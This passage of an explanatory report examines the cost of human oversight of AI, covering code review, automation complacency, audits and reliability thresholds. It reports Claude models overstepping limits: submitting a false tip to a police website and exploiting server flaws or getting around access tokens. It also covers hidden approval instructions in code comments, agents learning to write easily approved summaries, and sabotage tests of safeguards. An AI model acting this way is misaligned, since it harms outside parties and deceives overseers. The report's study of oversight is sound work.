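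VulnCheck also examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI had found, and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). About 4 percent of the total was therefore marked as fixed. Some repairs may be missing from the ledger, and maintainers have had little time to deal with the latest reports. But at four hours per repair, the other 4,866 would take one person nearly 19,500 hours, or about ten years of work, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

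People would have far less work if they could start with the flaws that attackers use. At 1.4 percent, that would be about 1,400 flaws out of 100,000. If each flaw took four hours to assess and repair, the work would drop from 400,000 hours to 5,600.

Nobody has that shorter list in advance. Attackers choose targets partly for reasons that have little to do with the code, such as who uses the software and what they could steal. They may start exploiting a flaw that nobody used last month after someone publishes a working attack. They can also learn about a flaw from its repair by comparing the old and new versions, then attack users who haven't updated. The records of past attacks are incomplete as well, since victims don't notice or report every attack.

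Because exploited flaws are so rare, even a good prediction tool produces many false alarms. Suppose a tool flags 90 percent of the flaws that attackers will exploit and 10 percent of the rest. Out of 100,000 flaws, it would flag 1,260 that attackers go on to exploit and 9,860 that they don't. People would have about 11,000 flaws to deal with first, a ninefold reduction instead of the 71-fold reduction that perfect prediction would give. They would also put off 140 flaws that attackers will exploit.

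If the total number of flaws has doubled and the share exploited is still 1.4 percent, the number of exploited flaws has doubled too, so a stable share doesn't mean the extra flaws are harmless. An organisation can still save a lot of work by ignoring flaws in software it doesn't run and by starting with systems that anyone on the internet can reach. To make these choices, it needs to know where people use the software, but not how capable the model that found the flaws was.

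### What AI code reviewers catch

Most software changes have no formal specification, so reviewers have to infer what the code should do. AI tools now do some of this work at most of the firms that Chen and Stratton studied. These tools are much cheaper than people, but unlike Lean's kernel, they can approve an incorrect change.

The evidence on how well AI agents review code is mixed. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* analyses 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects. In projects that adopted AI gradually or moved quickly to agents, reviews that involved agents reached decisions faster, especially when an agent started the review or several took part. Review quality did not improve in the same way. The comparison can't show that agents caused the faster decisions, because teams may send agents the simplest changes. Faster decisions also may not mean fewer hours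 of human work.

AI help may also direct people to the wrong problems. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI assistance reported more minor issues but no more serious defects. If a tool adds six comments to a change and each takes a minute to consider, it reduces human time only if it saves the reviewer more than six minutes elsewhere, which comments about variable names probably won't do.

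Another worry is that the model reviewing the code may share blind spots with the model that wrote it, because both may come from the same family. One remedy is to have several different models review each change and require all of them to approve it. But if none of the models can detect a certain fifth of all faults, adding more similar reviewers won't bring the share missed below 20 percent.

Requiring agreement also creates work for people. If three reviewers each wrongly block 5 percent of good changes, independently of one another, about 143 of every 1,000 good changes will have at least one objection. Someone then has to settle those disputes, which would take about 48 hours at 20 minutes each.

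### Should human review stop being mandatory?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that companies should stop requiring a person to review every change. He first claims that agents can meet all the usual goals of review at lower cost, from finding defects to spreading knowledge within a team. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, and he cites research at Microsoft concluding that review seldom finds deep bugs.

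He also claims that having AI write code and people review it is a dead end. People can't easily see subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines, so they approve changes as a formality while the queue grows. Finally, he claims that the remaining benefit of human review no longer justifies its cost for most routine changes. He would keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

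In a company with 100 developers who work 40 hours a week, review takes 400 to 600 hours a week at the rates he cites. If high-risk changes account for a tenth of that time, his rule would free 360 to 540 hours. The saving is smaller if, as he also describes, a person reads a summary of what the agents agreed on. At three minutes each, 1,000 summaries a week would take 50 hours.

The weakest part of Monperrus's case is the claim that agents already review well enough. Much of his evidence comes from SWE-bench, which measures whether a model can fix a known bug, whereas a reviewer has to notice a bug that nobody has reported. He calls for a controlled comparison of agents and people on changes with known defects, and says that without one, claims that either is better rest on indirect evidence. He also leaves open whether agents can reliably find faults in other agents' code. A company needs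 answers to both questions to know what it gives up by dropping human review.

His claim that people rubber-stamp AI code is also too general. At the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, reviewers spent more time reviewing and wrote more comments per change after the firms began using agents. Poor results from hurried reviews also don't show that people are bad at finding bugs. Kamalı and colleagues point to the formal inspections of the 1970s, in which trained teams worked through checklists and in some cases found up to 80 percent of errors before testing.

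Kamalı and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same bottleneck. They think faster code production makes review the main point of control over AI-written code, so AI should prepare the work while people keep the important decisions. A person would supervise agents that help describe the change, choose a suitable reviewer and look for faults. This approach keeps someone accountable and helps the team understand its own product, but it also keeps some of the review work that Monperrus wants to remove. If AI help halved a 30-minute review, 1,000 changes a week would still take 250 hours.

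Monperrus has a good answer to the common objection that only people can judge whether a change suits the overall design. He says that reviewers of individual changes seldom consider this anyway, and that teams should discuss design separately. His answer on prompt injection is less reassuring. An attacker could hide an instruction to approve the change in a code comment, and he acknowledges that no complete defence exists.

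Lean's kernel checks proofs mechanically, so instructions have no effect on it. In early 2026, a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input, as de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean*. For code like this, people can check the specification instead of reading the implementation. They might check, for example, that it requires decompressing a compressed file to always return the original. But a compression library is unusually easy to specify. A team redesigning a checkout page would struggle to write down everything the page must do, and would need people to look at the result.

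## Does falling human attention mean that less oversight is needed?

Engineers may spend fewer hours reviewing code because proofs and tests make reading it unnecessary, or because they have stopped reading carefully, and a record of their hours doesn't show which.

Counting reviewers' objections doesn't settle the matter either. With e and d again standing for the error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch, and leaving false alarms aside,

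share of outputs rejected = e × d

Suppose reviewers rejected 4.5 percent of an agent's changes last year and 0.9 percent this year. The agent's error rate may have fallen from 5 percent to 1 percent while reviewers kept catching 90 percent of errors, or it may have stayed at 5 percent while the share of errors reviewers caught fell from 90 percent to 18 percent. Reviewers now miss about 1 faulty change per 1,000 changes in the first case and 41 in the second. Either explanation could account for the rise in merges without human review and the growing use of automatic approval.

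### The irony of automation

In 1983, the researcher Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. When the machine fails, the poorly prepared operator has to step in just when the job demands the most skill.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who oversee AI agents have the same problem. An agent that keeps asking for permission causes approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users also lose skills because the agent now does the work that kept their judgement sharp, and newcomers may never acquire those skills. Users also lose track of the agent's plan and what it has already changed.

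Each problem affects oversight costs differently. Fatigue lowers d even if people spend the same number of hours on review. A reviewer with weaker skills needs more time to catch the same errors, if they can catch them at all. Someone who has lost track of the agent's work has to catch up before correcting it, so a two-minute correction may take twenty minutes.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Approval rates and the need for careful checking would then both rise.

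### What researchers have measured

Some of the evidence comes from people checking AI systems' work. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made less effort when the AI was confident, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. Both studies found weak checking, but neither followed the same people over time to see whether overseeing agents made them worse at it.

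Mitchell and colleagues cite a study with early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But the study did not test whether those people had become worse at finding mistakes in an essay.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies of older kinds of automation, with error rates of around 55 percent even though the pilots had the information they needed to catch the fault. In two hypothetical examples, the article argues that radiologists will come to trust accurate AI in the same way, and that lawyers who only review AI-drafted contracts may lose the judgement that comes from drafting them.

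The claim that overseeing agents wears down people's ability to oversee them is therefore still mostly an inference. It is plausible, especially for skills that need regular practice, but nobody knows how large the effect is. Researchers could measure it by testing two groups of reviewers on the same known errors every month for a year, with only one group still doing some of the underlying work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how oversight ability declines in different settings.

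They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is under way. This difference makes adapting harder but not impossible. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often, which may be a successful adaptation.

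### When less attention is better supervision

Someone who has just approved 200 harmless actions is unlikely to examine the next one closely. Interrupting an agent only when something important is at stake can therefore be better supervision than approving every action.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, and a user who spends six seconds reviewing each one catches 30 percent of the dangerous ones. The review takes 20 minutes. If a tool instead flags four actions and the user reads each carefully for two minutes, the review takes eight minutes. If the tool flags 80 percent of the dangerous actions and the user recognises 90 percent of those, the user catches 72 percent of all dangerous actions. But if the tool flags only 30 percent, the user catches 27 percent, slightly fewer than without the tool.

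Mitchell and colleagues agree that expert attention is scarce and that people should save it for decisions that need it. They recommend limiting what an agent may do without approval, having software check whatever doesn't require judgement, and grouping related actions so that a person can review them together. They disagree with people who favour fewer interruptions mostly about whether today's agents give users enough information to know when to check on them.

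### A weak model with access to real websites

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached detectives. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*).

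Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a fee or access token that protected data. Some involved US government websites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

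The false tip was possible because the model could submit forms on real websites, which takes very little ability. An oversight budget based on benchmark scores would therefore have put the effort in the wrong place. Blocking form submissions would have prevented the tip without anyone having to review the model's actions. Ability still matters in some of the other cases, because a stronger model with the same access could find more flaws to exploit.

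The case also shows why a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a system needs little oversight. For 81 days, the police didn't complain because they didn't know about the tip.

### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models act against people's intentions, as "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence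 suggested.

Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Later claims concern the models' alignment and the company's ability to stop harmful actions. If models become capable enough to make the first claim false, the company will have to rely on the later ones, which Jurkovic and colleagues found less convincing.

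As with red-teaming, a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, and risk could rise steeply during that time without causing one. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 1 percent chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, a 1 percent chance that it is able to succeed, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards miss the attempt. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then 0.005 percent. If a new model has a 50 percent chance of being able to succeed, the risk rises fiftyfold to 0.25 percent, but the company would still almost certainly see no catastrophe that year.

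Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to reduce chemical and biological risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

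Oversight of the most capable models therefore has to grow with their abilities, even if nothing has gone wrong and people use them as before. For a small model like Haiku 4.5, controlling what it can access may help more than extra testing.

### Measuring what oversight misses

To tell whether people are spending less on oversight because they need less of it, a company has to measure more than spending. Chan and colleagues propose several measures that work best in combination:

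| Measure | What a company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI suggested the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Staff time | Hours spent reviewing AI output, which software could estimate from activity on screen | Hours don't reveal how hard someone was concentrating |
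| Later audits | Defects in a random sample of AI output, when people found them and what review the output had received | Some defects take a long time to surface |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take, and with what human approval | Practice may differ from the list |

Permissions and high-stakes use suggest how much oversight a system needs, while staff time measures how much people provide. The audits are the only direct check on what oversight missed.

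Suppose a company audited its AI model's changes last year and found defects in 6 percent of those nobody had reviewed and 2 percent of those someone had. This year the figures are 3 percent and 2 percent. If the two groups of changes were otherwise similar, the model now makes half as many errors, but reviewers catch only a third of them instead of two-thirds. The need for oversight has fallen, and so has the quality of review. To make the groups similar, the company could choose at random which low-risk changes to leave unreviewed.

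An audit can also miss a problem by leaving out relevant records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records of tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but it had overlooked some relevant records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case among them, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious. People would have needed more than 150,000 hours to read those 9.2 million records at one minute each.

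Planting known errors is a quicker way to measure d. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, a low rejection rate is probably good news, whereas catching only 4 suggests they have stopped reading carefully. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about it could leave files open longer.

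### Reliability, review and cost together

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present READY, a method for calculating how much human review an organisation needs to reach the reliability it requires. They tested it on 16 AI systems and 750 medical audit questions, such as whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was.

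For each system, the researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold. Answers above it went through automatically, and a person would review the rest. They then tested the threshold on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of a 95 percent confidence bound reached the target. The calculation is

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

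Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but to reach a 76 percent target, Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 percent of its cases reviewed and GPT-5.4 needed 39.2 percent. GPT-5.4 needed more review because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were about 84 percent accurate, and the researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of their cases right, which gives an overall reliability of 85.6 percent. If each review took ten minutes, 10,000 cases would require about 490 hours of review with Sonnet 5 and 650 with GPT-5.4.

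GLM-5.2 failed to qualify because the lower bound on its reliability was 72.5 percent, even though it sent only 10.9 percent of cases to people. Cost figures alone would have favoured it, but reporting reliability next to the amount of review shows that the saving came with too much risk of missing the target.

The main weakness is that nobody measured how well the human reviewers did. The analysis also assumes that they succeed 90 percent of the time however many cases they review, which Mitchell and colleagues doubt. To address this, Chatrath and colleagues calculate the lowest success rate at which each system would still qualify. It is 67.7 percent for Sonnet 5, 80.5 percent for GPT-5.4 and 89 percent for GPT-5.6-Luna. If fatigue cut reviewers' success rate to 80 percent, only Sonnet 5 would still qualify.

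### Two clean tests

To isolate the effect of ability, researchers would have the same reviewers check work from an older and a newer model, with the tasks and stakes held fixed. Reviewers would see the work in random order, without knowing which model produced it. The researchers would measure how many minutes of review each model's work needed to reach the same reliability. They would also plant known errors to check whether reviewers were saving time by missing more.

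READY comes close to this test, because all 16 systems faced the same cases and the same target. The two most accurate systems that qualified, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, needed people to review 21 and 22 percent of cases. The three least accurate needed 34 to 68 percent. More capable systems therefore tended to need less review for the same job. One exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was more accurate than several others but could qualify only if people reviewed every case. It used only five confidence levels, so no threshold could separate its good answers from its bad ones well enough. The study measures review in cases instead of minutes, and the cases that a better model leaves to people may take longer.

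A second test would change the stakes while keeping the model fixed. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers identical code, telling one group it was for an internal prototype and the other it would handle customers' payments. This would show how much more oversight people provide when they think errors matter more. To find out how much more oversight the payment code requires, the researchers would set a stricter limit on missed errors for that code and measure how long reviewers took to meet it.

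Chatrath and colleagues did something similar by raising the reliability target for the same systems. At a target of 85 percent, every system needed people to review more than 90 percent of cases. Part of that increase comes from the method, which adds a five-point safety margin when choosing the threshold. The margin raises the target to 90 percent, the success rate assumed for human reviewers, so a system can reach it only by sending them nearly every case.

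Results from the two tests might look like this, in invented hours of review needed for the same amount of code:

| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal prototype** | 20 | 12 |
| **Payment system** | 60 | 36 |

The better model cuts the hours by 40 percent in both rows, and the payment system triples them in both columns. A company that used the older model for prototypes and then used the better model for its payment system would go from 20 hours to 36. Someone reading its records might conclude that a more capable model takes more hours to oversee, although the increase came entirely from the higher stakes.

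Researchers can't run the second test with catastrophic stakes. Chan and colleagues propose instructing an AI system to sabotage research in an isolated copy of a company's systems, then counting how many attempts the company's safeguards catch. Repeating this with each new model could reveal a decline in detection before any real harm occurred. But a model that is told to sabotage research may do it differently from one that does so unprompted, so a high detection rate would be only partly reassuring.
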